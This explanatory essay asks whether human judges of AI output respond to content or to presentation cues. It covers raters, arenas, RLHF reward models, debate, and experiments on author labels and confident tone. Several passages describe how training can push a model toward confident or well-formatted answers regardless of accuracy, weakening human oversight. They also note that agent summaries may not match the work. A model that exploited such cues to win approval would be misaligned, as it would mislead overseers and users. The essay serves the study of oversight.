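# Do human overseers judge AI outputs by presentation or by content?

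## What a human judge of AI output sees

Paid raters score AI answers so that companies can train new models on the scores. Members of the public vote on which of two chatbots answered better, and professionals review AI-written code or reports before anyone acts on them. All of these people see the layout and tone of the work as well as its substance, and sometimes a list of references or the name of the model. Researchers have tried to measure how much these features affect people's judgments compared with the substance. If the features strongly affect those judgments, human approval is a weaker check on AI systems than it seems.

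A homeowner in the United States might ask a chatbot why a circuit breaker trips whenever the kettle and toaster run together. The chatbot answers that the kettle draws 1,500 watts and the toaster 900, which at 120 volts comes to 20 amps, and that the breaker is rated for 15. It recommends running one appliance at a time or fitting a 20-amp breaker. The explanation is right, but fitting the larger breaker is dangerous because the wire in a 15-amp circuit is usually too thin for 20 amps, and the breaker is there to keep that wire from overheating.

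Suppose two raters receive this answer. One sees two plain paragraphs with a "probably" in the first line and no model name. The other sees the same explanation and the same bad advice, but with headings, five citations, a tone of certainty, and a well-known model's name at the top. Which of these differences should change the rating?

Even in this simple case, it is not obvious that a rater should ignore the headings, citations, tone and name. The headings perhaps deserve a little credit if they help the homeowner find the right paragraph. The citations could matter a great deal if one of them leads to a wiring guide that rules out the larger breaker, but they add nothing if all five are irrelevant. The confident tone should arguably lower the score, since part of the confidence is misplaced. The name adds nothing for a rater who is an electrician, but a rater who knows nothing about wiring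 might reasonably take it as evidence of how often such answers are right.

### Content and presentation cues

The content of an output is what it says or does, including its facts, reasoning and code, and whether it covers what the user needed. A presentation cue is any feature that a judge can react to without checking the content. The same feature can be either, depending on what the judge does. Citations, for example, are a presentation cue if a rater only notices how many there are, but content if the rater opens and reads them.

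The cues fall into four groups. Provenance labels state who or what made an output, such as "written by AI" or the name of a model. A label may be false, and a researcher can change it without changing the text, which makes it the easiest cue to study. Confidence wording covers hedges such as "probably" and "it may be", expressions of certainty such as "clearly", and flat assertions with neither. Citations include links, footnotes and the names of journals or institutions, and a judge can react to their number or prestige without following any of them. The last group is formatting and length, which covers headings, bold type, lists, tables and word count. These belong together because headings and lists also add length, and because a program can count all of them.

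In literary theory, the material around a text is called the paratext. Genette (1991), in *Introduction to the Paratext*, included in it the author's name, the title, the preface, typographical choices, and even facts about the author that readers happen to know. He asked how anyone would read Joyce's *Ulysses* if it had a different title, and placed the paratext in an "undecided zone" between the inside of the work and the outside. A provenance label fits this description well. Confidence wording does not, because it is inside the sentences and changes what they claim. "The circuit is probably overloaded" is a different claim from "the circuit is overloaded." Formatting is also inside the output, even if typography counts as paratext. People who think a good table is part of a good explanation will count a vote for the table as a vote for content, and defining the terms won't settle their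 disagreement with people who think otherwise.

Cue validity is how well a cue separates good outputs from bad ones in the setting where people use it. If 80% of the answers with citations are correct in some setting, and 50% of the answers without them, then citations are a valid cue there, and a judge who relies on them does better than one who guesses. Judges can react to a cue whether or not it is valid, but the case for relying on it depends on its validity. Validity can also differ between kinds of author. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that laypeople can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence or crispness, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert domains.

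### Where the judgements go

In a rating, a judge scores one output on its own, say 4 out of 5. In a preference comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs. Rating requires the judge to keep a standard in mind, which can shift, whereas comparing only requires seeing how two outputs on the screen differ. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models, illustrates the comparison with two answers to a question about the capital of France. One is the single word "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator in the example prefers the longer answer, but the recorded vote doesn't show whether that preference is for more information or for more words.

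The form judges use to record their verdicts also matters. Some forms allow ties. An early one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so every judge had to favor one output.

The largest consequence of these verdicts comes through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out three steps:

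1. Developers train a language model until it can follow a user's questions and instructions.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to score outputs.
3. The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

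RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, but it is the part where human taste enters most directly. No person reads the answers in step 3 as the model produces them. If the raters in step 2 rated answers higher for having headings, the reward model can learn to do the same, and it will then score far more answers this way than any group of people could read. Developers may use a fixed set of comparisons or, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, collect new ones adaptively during training, in which case the raters judge answers from a model that earlier ratings have already shaped. Developers can also replace the human rater with an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates outputs and may respond to presentation cues in its own way.

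Some of the comparisons come from the public through arenas, which are sites where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models and the operator turns the votes into a ranking. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side, and presses a button to choose one, call a tie, or declare that "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to set a consistent grading rubric for so many different people.

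The site hides the models' names until after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker, since a chatbot may well give its own name when a user asks. An arena therefore removes most of the provenance label but leaves the other three families of cues visible. LMArena told its users that the preferences they expressed in these votes had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

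Two more settings involve fewer people and higher stakes. In expert review, someone with relevant training, such as a physician or a senior programmer, examines an AI system's work before others rely on it. The expert often knows that an AI system produced the work and may know which one. In agent approval, a user judges the actions of an agent, an AI system that edits files, runs programs or sends messages on the user's behalf. The user may have to allow or refuse a step, or accept a finished task. Often the user first reads the agent's own summary of what it did. Someone who approves based on that summary has judged a description of the work, which may not match the files themselves.

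All of this presumes that the judge could tell good work from bad with enough effort, but in an example from AISI, a model writes code for judges who cannot tell just from reading it whether or how it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. AISI assumes that an output has a true quality that somebody could in theory establish, even when the judge cannot, and describes the aim as reducing hard judgements to easier ones that people make reliably. One way to do this is to give the judge an AI assistant.

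In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that each side will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the exchange, not solve the problem alone. In the kitchen example, one system would recommend the larger breaker and its opponent would bring up the thickness of the wire.

To find out whether the opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for an answer that may be wrong, and a judge decides whether to accept it. In both setups a person judges written arguments, so presentation cues are still present.

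### From votes to scores

A pile of comparisons does not rank anything by itself. The usual way to turn votes into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 for contests of all kinds. It gives each competitor one number. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the model predicts that A wins 1/1.37, or about 73%, of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on differences. Leaderboards often rescale the scores to resemble chess ratings, where a difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. On that scale, a difference of 1 becomes about 174 points.

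In practice, the analyst starts with the votes and looks for the scores that make them most probable. An arena leaderboard gives each model a single score. In RLHF, the reward model scores each answer to a given prompt, and training adjusts the reward model until the answer that people chose tends to score above the one they rejected.

The Bradley-Terry model scores answers from judges' choices without accounting for their reasons. Suppose two answers have identical content, but one has headings and judges choose it 60% of the time. The model scores that answer about 0.41 higher, the same as if it had won those votes by being more accurate. Lambert lists what a reward model has to compress into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the voting interface.

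A more basic problem is that a single scale cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert notes that real preferences over complex material can be circular. The formula can include extra terms, however, so an analyst can add the difference in length between two answers and estimate how much it contributes to the result. Style control uses this method to estimate how models would rank if their answers did not differ in measured features such as length and formatting.

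### Experiments and vote records

One of the two main kinds of evidence about presentation cues is the fixed-content experiment, in which people judge the same text under different cues. The researcher randomly assigns people to versions, so the groups differ only by chance in knowledge or strictness, and a reliable gap between their average ratings must come from the cue. This is about as strong as evidence of cause and effect gets, but it applies only to the judges, texts and cue tested.

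An experiment that attaches a famous model's name to answers at random does not settle whether judges are wrong to react to the name. Random assignment removes any link between name and quality that exists outside the experiment, so the name cannot help judges identify better answers. A judge who has learned over months of use that one model makes fewer mistakes will therefore look biased in the experiment, even though the same preference might lead to sensible decisions at work.

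It is also harder to vary tone than labels while keeping content fixed, because rewriting a passage to sound surer tends to change what it claims. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied tone by giving language models hidden instructions, for instance to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. The models then wrote different answers, which might contain different numbers of real mistakes. To account for this, the researchers annotated a subset of 300 examples for each type of error, estimated the true error rates, and compared them with what the crowdworkers had marked. This fixes much of the problem, but the result then depends on the quality of the researchers' own annotations, which they say are not strictly unbiased.

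The other kind of evidence comes from votes that people cast while using AI for their own purposes. A regression on these votes estimates how an answer's chance of winning varies with a measured feature, such as length, when the other measured features are the same. This method draws on actual users, in numbers that no laboratory could recruit, and can study several features at once. But nobody assigned the features at random. If longer answers win more often, voters may like length, or better models may write longer answers. Hosking and colleagues had the same difficulty with assertiveness and ratings of overall quality. Assertiveness may make an answer seem better, or quality may make it seem more assertive, and either would produce a correlation between the two ratings.

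*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how much work it takes to rule out such alternatives. It used 1,260,967 Arena votes to test whether judges had become stricter over time. A growing share of "both are bad" votes could mean they had, since the button records an absolute verdict that neither answer met the voter's own threshold. But the share could also have grown because users had begun to ask harder questions, companies had changed the models behind the names, the site had altered its interface, or different people had started voting.

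Chen and colleagues therefore kept only models with fixed versions, compared the same pair of models across months, adjusted for the type of prompt, and followed individual voters. But they could recognise voters only by an identifier derived from a network address, so two people in one household may look like one. The log they used also records the length of each answer but not its text, so an analyst can adjust for length but can't check whether, for example, advice about a circuit breaker was safe.

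## Three views of what drives the verdict

People disagree about how much a rater's verdict depends on content and how much on presentation cues, and about whether it is a mistake to let those cues count at all.

On the substitution view, judges go by presentation cues because checking the content would take too much effort. On the information view, cues are evidence of quality and sometimes part of it, so it is sensible for judges to use them. On the conditional view, judges rely on cues heavily in some settings and hardly at all in others, depending mainly on how much effort checking takes, what the judge already knows, and whether anyone is adjusting outputs to display the cue because judges reward it. The same person can hold different views about different cues, for instance that judges are right to reward headings but not a confident tone.

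### Cues as a substitute for checking

A rater can add up the watts in the circuit-breaker answer in a few seconds, and the sum is right. To find the dangerous part, the rater has to think to ask how thick the wire is, which the answer doesn't mention, and then look it up. The answer's confident tone is obvious immediately. A rater who earns a fixed fee per answer gives up ten minutes of earnings to do a ten-minute check, while the benefit goes to the developer and the homeowner. The rater may also never hear that the advice was bad, and so never learn how often tone misleads.

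Social psychologists have studied this kind of shortcut for decades. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, distinguished two routes by which a message changes minds. People think through the arguments on the central route and go by cues, such as who is speaking, on the peripheral route. Petty and Cacioppo built this into the elaboration likelihood model, where "elaboration" means thinking about the substance of a message and ranges from none to a great deal. Shelly Chaiken's similar heuristic-systematic model distinguishes systematic processing, in which people weigh all the useful information they have, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule, such as "experts are right", to a small part of it.

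Chaiken (1980) varied how many arguments a message contained and how likable its source was. People who felt involved in the issue changed their opinions more when they got six arguments, and likability made no difference to them. Uninvolved people changed their opinions more when the source was likable, regardless of the number of arguments. In a second experiment, one argument from a likable source persuaded uninvolved people more than five from an unlikable one, while involved people showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. The strength of the arguments had more effect on involved students, and whether the endorser was a sports celebrity or an ordinary citizen had more effect on uninvolved ones.

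The substitution view also requires that raters of AI answers usually resemble the uninvolved students. This is plausible for someone judging advice about a stranger's kitchen with forty more answers to go, but less so for someone judging advice about their own. The involved participants in Chaiken's study may not be a clear example of attention to content either, since a reader can be impressed by the number of arguments without weighing any of them.

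The best-known case of style beating substance is an experiment that Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published in 1973, in which a professional actor lectured as "Dr Myron L. Fox", a supposed authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He spoke warmly and wittily about game theory and the education of physicians, but the talk was a mixture of contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes. He was seen by 55 people in three groups, according to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the experiment. Over 90% of them said that the lecture had stimulated their thinking, David Walker notes in an *Editorial* for the journal *ergo*. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect'* that nine said they had read Dr Fox's publications, and Knight (1977) adds in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that no listener saw through the performance.

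The questionnaire made this result easier to get. One question was whether the speaker seemed interested in the subject, and an honest listener would have had to say yes. There were no questions about whether anyone had understood the lecture or learned anything from it, and there was no comparison lecture with real content.

For *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974), Ware and Williams filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. Each lecture made 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, with either a lively or a flat delivery. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it, and took a 26-question test.

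| Delivery | Substantive points | Mean rating | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Students rated the 26-point lecture well above the 14-point one when the delivery was flat, but their ratings of the 26-point and 4-point lectures did not differ significantly when it was lively. So the students could tell a full lecture from a thin one, but their ratings did not reflect the difference when the speaker was entertaining.

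The last column is a problem for the substitution view, though. Students who saw the lively lecture with 4 points scored the same on the test as those who saw the flat lecture with 26. If a good lecture is one that leaves students knowing more, delivery was part of what made these lectures good. Ware and Williams could not tell whether the lively lectures taught more or only made students try harder on the test.

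Forty years later, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students. The students again rated the lecture favourably, even when the researchers dropped the speaker's grand introduction, warned students about the tendency to agree with any statement, or, as Kurtz describes, used a class that had studied game theory. But when Peer and Babad asked the students whether they had learned anything, almost all of them said no; they had enjoyed the lecture but knew it was empty.

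This weakens the claim that style fools people, but I would not call it good news for anyone who relies on ratings.

 A university that hired on the strength of the questionnaire would still have hired Dr Fox.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's name affects how expert reviewers judge a full paper. The study used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both were members of the research team and worked at the same institute. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. The main comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author, and then received the paper under Smith's name, Inoua's name, or neither.

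Under Smith's name, 22.6% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% when no name was given and 65.4% under Inoua's name. The shares who wanted only minor changes or none were 58.8%, 23.6% and 9.9%, respectively. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, and even that the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which one favourable impression raises the ratings of everything else. Reviewers with more citations of their own were no less affected by the name.

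This is strong evidence for the substitution view, because these judges had relevant training and the full text. But the experiment covered only one paper, one laureate and one field. Nobody knows how good the paper was, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers who saw Smith's name were too kind or those who saw Inoua's were too harsh. The penalty for an unknown name may also be smaller in ordinary reviewing, since reviewers who saw Inoua's name in the invitation and still agreed to review were milder than those who first saw it on the manuscript.

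### Cues as information

Smith and Inoua wrote the paper together, so both names were accurate. A reviewer who knows that a laureate's papers usually hold up learns something from seeing Smith's name. In a *Financial Times* column reposted by Equality by Lot (2022), Anjana Ahuja noted that one might defend this bias as a reasonable shortcut, since prizes are one benchmark of quality. She then turned to the worries about it.

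In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) made a more general version of the argument. They proposed replacing the two routes to persuasion with one, arguing that cues and arguments are functionally equivalent kinds of evidence. Someone who thinks "an electrician wrote this, and electricians are usually right about wiring" is drawing a conclusion from evidence, just like someone who adds up the watts. Because this is a theory of how people reason, it does not establish whether a particular cue is good evidence, but it does remove the assumption that using a cue means not thinking.

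How good the evidence is depends on cue validity, and Bayes' rule turns that into a number. Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's answers are correct. This is the prior, the probability a judge should assign before looking at an answer. Suppose also that confident wording appears in 80% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Then, for a confident answer,

P(correct | confident) = (0.60 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60) = 0.48 / 0.72 ≈ 0.67

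Out of 100 answers, 48 are confident and correct, and 24 are confident and wrong. Of the 28 hedged answers, 12 (43%) are correct. A judge who accepts every answer is right 60 times. A judge who accepts the confident answers and rejects the hedged ones is right 64 times, by accepting 48 correct answers and rejecting 16 wrong ones. This is a modest gain, but it takes almost no effort.

The calculation is easier to extend with odds. The prior odds that an answer is correct are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Confident wording appears in 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.33. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 2 to 1, or the same 67%.

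Now give the judge a minute to look for mistakes. Suppose a quick look finds a mistake in half of the wrong answers and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then doubles the odds, so the judge should be 75% sure without considering the tone, and 80% sure if the answer is also confident. A judge with little time therefore does best by using both the quick look and the tone. (This assumes that mistakes are as easy to spot in confident answers as in hedged ones, which is exactly what someone who holds the substitution view would deny.)

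A further argument for layout is that a clear answer is better than an unclear one with the same facts. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants on devices such as headings and typographical emphasis in teaching materials. On average, these devices helped people remember and apply the material, and reduced the mental effort they reported. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that learning from a text is a different task from choosing between two answers. But the homeowner with the tripping breaker is trying to learn something, and headings might well help. They would also make the advice to fit a larger breaker easier to find, so the value of a clear layout depends on the content.

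### Reliance that depends on conditions

The same arithmetic shows when a cue should stop mattering. If the judge replaces the quick look with a check that catches 95% of wrong answers, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 20. The judge should then be 96.8% sure without considering the tone, or 97.6% sure if the answer is confident. A confident tone raises the judge's certainty by less than one percentage point here, compared with seven for a judge who has checked nothing. So a judge can be right to rely on tone before checking an answer and to ignore it after a check this thorough.

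The persuasion research suggests that people often shift in this way. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues lose influence as people think harder about the arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson set out several possible reasons that Petty offered for this. By the time people give their opinion, they may have half forgotten the cue, the arguments may outweigh it, or they may remember it and decide that it is irrelevant. Which reason applies could matter in practice, because a rater who has forgotten the model's name might be influenced by it again if the rating form shows it next to the score.

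A cue can also lead people to examine the content. Kruglanski and Thompson describe an experiment in which a socially attractive source led people to read the arguments more carefully, and they agreed more when the arguments were strong and less when they were weak. A famous model's name might have the same effect on a rater who is deciding which answers to read closely. But caring more about an issue does not always reduce reliance on cues. In another study they describe, people with a strong preference for certainty were more influenced by an expert source when the issue mattered to them personally.

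Different cues also have different effects on the same kind of judge. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings, whereas Huber and colleagues measured a large gap. Perhaps a laureate's name is a much stronger cue than a good university, or perhaps an abstract is short enough to judge on its merits. Yet *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations favoured famous authors, top universities and top companies.

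The judge's knowledge should matter for a similar reason. An electrician can easily see the problem with the larger breaker, so has little need to rely on the tone. But the reviewers in the Nobel experiment were specialists too, and more experience made no difference. A supporter of the conditional view can reply that citations measure seniority, which is a poor guide to whether a reviewer could quickly verify this particular paper. That may be true, but replies like this expose a weakness in the conditional view, which can accommodate any result if there are enough conditions to choose from. The view is therefore not very useful unless its supporters say beforehand where cues will matter and where they won't.

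The condition that matters most for AI is whether someone is optimising the cue. Suppose a developer trains the chatbot on ratings that favour confident answers, until 95% of its answers are confident, whether correct or not. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so a confident answer is 60% likely to be correct, the same as any other answer. A judge who keeps the old habit still estimates 67%. If this judge keeps accepting confident answers and rejecting hedged ones, 59 verdicts out of 100 will be right, slightly fewer than if the judge accepted everything. The habit was a good one when it formed, and the judge can't tell from individual answers that it is out of date.

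### When relying on a cue is an error

The simplest error is to rely on a cue that predicts accuracy poorly in the current setting. Someone who has learned that colleagues who sound sure are usually right may apply the same rule to a chatbot whose tone is unrelated to its accuracy. The error is worse when judges compare answers. A judge who applies the rule gives a confident answer a 67% chance of being correct and a hedged one 43%, and so clearly prefers the confident one. If the cue is worthless, both have a 60% chance and the right verdict is a tie, but the judge will record a preference, and on some rating forms a strong one.

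A judge can also count a valid cue twice. Suppose a confident tone raises the odds from 1.5 to 2, as it should. The tone also makes the reasoning seem more solid, and the judge treats this impression as separate evidence and multiplies by 1.33 again. The result is 73% instead of 67%, although the judge has learned nothing new. This may have happened in the Nobel experiment. A reviewer could reasonably trust the paper more because of Smith's name, but the name should not also have made the figures look more appropriate. An editor who reads the favourable report and then adds more trust because of the name counts it yet again.

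The hardest error to avoid comes from cues that the judged system controls. A chatbot can write confidently or add five citations whether or not it is right. It usually has less control over a provenance label, which the website or the employer attaches, although the company that sells the model may have spent a lot of money on the brand's reputation. A cue can stay informative under optimisation if it is harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. A link to a wiring guide that supports the advice meets this condition, but only for a judge who opens the link, and that judge is then checking content.

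### Questions that divide the views

1. **Does naming the author or the model change the rating?** On the information view, a label should matter about as much as the real difference in quality that it points to, and should matter less once the judge has examined the work. Large effects on judges who could easily have checked would favour the substitution view.
2. **Do confident wording and citations hide errors?** It is not enough to know that people like confident answers, since confidence might go with accuracy. The telling measurement is whether judges miss more mistakes in a confident answer than in a hedged one.
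3. **Are formatting and length a distortion or part of quality?** If headings help people understand an answer, then a ranking that adjusts for headings throws away something useful. If they only win votes, the adjustment removes a bias.
4. **Do checking and expertise bring judgement back to content?** The conditional view depends heavily on this, since it implies that cheaper checks and better-informed judges should make cues matter less. If cues keep their influence over experts who have time and tools, the substitution view gains.
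5. **What does training on these judgements do to a model?** Even if raters are right to use a cue today, training may weaken the link between the cue and quality. That would leave the information view correct about the first round of ratings and wrong about later ones.
6. **Does debate protect the judge?** An opponent who points out that the wire is too thin makes checking much cheaper. But an opponent can also be confident and wrong, and debate may do little about errors that judges make systematically, a problem that the UK's AI Security Institute is also studying.

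## Does naming the author or the model change the rating?

A provenance label can shift all ratings by the same amount, and it may also change how well they separate good work from bad. If raters take half a point off every answer labeled "AI-generated", the penalty does little harm when all the answers carry that label, because it doesn't change how they compare with one another. The label does more harm if it leads raters to overlook more mistakes, because they then approve bad answers along with good ones.

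Only an experimenter who knows which texts are flawed can detect that second effect. Most label experiments, like the one with the Nobel laureate's paper, use texts of unknown quality, so they can't show whether a label made the ratings more or less accurate.

### Bad arguments with a human label

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) used short reader comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as the argument that a practice must be right because people have always followed it. The researchers asked 505 American adults, recruited through the paid-study site Prolific, to each rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments from 1 to 5. People had written all of the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers told one group that a human had written them, another that an AI had, and two more that a human and an AI had shared the work.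 They didn't tell a fifth group who had written the comments.

| Stated author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label. Fallacious comments scored almost a full point higher when raters believed a human had written them, which removed about 70% of the usual penalty for bad reasoning. The AI label left ratings close to the unlabelled ones, and chance could easily produce the gap between 2.53 and 2.40 (p = 0.52).

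Content still had the larger effect overall. Averaged over the five groups, a fallacy lowered a comment's rating by about one point, whereas no label moved the average rating of all comments by more than half a point from the unlabelled level. But the human label had a larger effect on fallacious comments, the case that matters most for oversight. It added 0.95 points to their rating, more than twice the 0.42 points that a fallacy still took off under that label.

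The most likely explanation is that people checked less when they believed a human was the main author. These participants spent about 25 minutes on the task, compared with 28 minutes for everyone else, and were just as confident in their ratings. They may instead have read almost as closely but more charitably, treating a person's bad argument as a loosely worded opinion. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the result is the same for anyone who relies on the ratings.

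Participants responded to the label "human with AI assistance" much as they did to "human", and to "AI with human assistance" much as they did to "AI". They took the first to mean a person's ideas polished by a machine, and the second to mean a machine's ideas corrected by a person. If this carries over to the workplace, readers will judge a consultancy's report less harshly when it is labelled "written by our team with AI assistance" than when it is labelled "AI-generated, checked by our team", even if the process was the same.

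There are reasons to treat these numbers cautiously. The raters were members of the public, half of the comments they saw were flawed, and even expert annotators often disagree about whether a comment in this collection contains a fallacy. The unlabelled group may also be an unusual baseline. When Nahar and colleagues asked all participants to rank the kinds of source by preference, 461 of the 505 put undisclosed authorship last. Perhaps the people who were told nothing about the author were unusually suspicious. If so, the AI label looks harmless partly because the comparison group was already suspicious.

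The risk is lower for people paid to rate chatbot answers, because they usually know that an AI system wrote them. It is greater when a reviewer doesn't know this, for instance when a programmer submits AI-written code under their own name and a colleague reviews it as a person's work.

### The penalty for AI authorship

When people judge a text by taste, an AI label can lower their rating even if nothing is wrong with the text. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these in English translation, had GPT-4 write its own version of each, and asked 556 people which of the two passages better matched the named style. Some participants saw no authors' names, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

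Without labels, people chose the GPT-4 passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels the share fell to 47.8%, and with reversed labels, which presented GPT-4's passage as Queneau's, it rose to 61.5%. Haverals and Martin measure attribution bias as the difference between the last two figures, 13.7 percentage points.

The Bradley-Terry formula puts the effects of the label and the writing on the same scale. When readers don't know who wrote which passage, the GPT-4 passages' 55.3% share corresponds to a score advantage of 0.21. Reversed labels raise that advantage to 0.47, and correct labels turn it into a disadvantage of 0.09. Because the label helps the GPT-4 passages in one condition and hurts them in the other, its own effect is half the distance between the scores in the two labeled conditions, or about 0.28. The effect of the human label was therefore slightly larger than the whole difference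 that readers perceived between the passages without labels. It would equal about 48 points on a leaderboard with the usual chess-style scale.

Some of this may be a response to fame, like the effect of Vernon Smith's name on reviewers of an economics paper. The human label named a literary author ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)"). Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels ("Human-authored" and "AI-authored") only on language models. They also showed both labels side by side, which makes authorship hard to ignore. Participants took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 seconds with them, which suggests that they used the labels in place of some of the reading.

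Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans found the same penalty for writing other than Queneau's. In 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in total, readers valued creative writing less when they learned that AI had produced it. The researchers call this the AI disclosure penalty.

Labeling factual writing as AI-generated can also lower its ratings, though the effect can be small. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. About half saw a version that ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it, and they rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale. This sample deserves more weight than most because the survey company drew it at random from postal addresses, whereas participants in most such experiments have signed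 up to a website to earn money.

Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, when about half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. They first gave some participants a short explanation of what the technology does and how news publishers use it. Contrary to their expectations, the label had a weaker effect on perceived accuracy for those participants. The penalty may therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity, in which case it should be smaller among people who work with AI every day. Familiarity may not prevent the opposite error, though. Most participants in the fallacy experiment used AI tools at least a few times a week, and a human label still made them much more lenient.

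### Small, missing and reversed effects

Other experiments have found little or no penalty. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) studied advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. They used 50 pieces of advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, chosen because earlier readers had found them especially human-sounding. Each participant rated five pieces, all with the same label regardless of who had written them. In the first experiment, the label had no reliable effect on how satisfied people said they would be with the advice.

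Of the 931 people who started the study by Festor and colleagues, 288 (31%) could not correctly recall what the instructions had told them about the author. The researchers left these people out of the analysis. The exclusions were uneven, leaving 268 people in the AI-label group but only 155 in the group without a label, so the groups may no longer have been as alike as random assignment had made them. The remaining participants could pick the right label from a list at the end, but some may not have had it in mind while rating.

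In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page, beside a small picture of a robot or a person. This time, advice with the AI label scored lower for overall quality than advice with the human label (3.60 versus 3.91), a small effect by the usual standards (d = 0.26, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). The AI label also lowered ratings of whether the author seemed to share the friend's feelings, but had no reliable effect on ratings of whether the author seemed to recognise them.

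The real author mattered about twice as much as the stated one. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.05 and the human advice 3.46, regardless of label. This is a problem for the information view, which holds that a label should move ratings in the direction of the quality difference it indicates. Readers preferred the AI's advice but rated it lower when it was labeled as AI. The literary experiment had the same pattern, since people who saw no labels slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. A defender of the information view could reply that readers learned to mark down AI writing when it was worse, and that this was reasonable until recently. That may well be true, but it would mean the label is now an outdated cue.

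In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that author labels had no reliable effect on ratings of short stories. They had a Claude model write two stories of about 200 words, and attributed them to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to nobody. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. This is weak evidence that labels don't matter, because the analysis included only 254 people. Going by the reported averages and spreads, the true difference between the human and AI labels could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 points in the AI's favour to 0.6 points against it.

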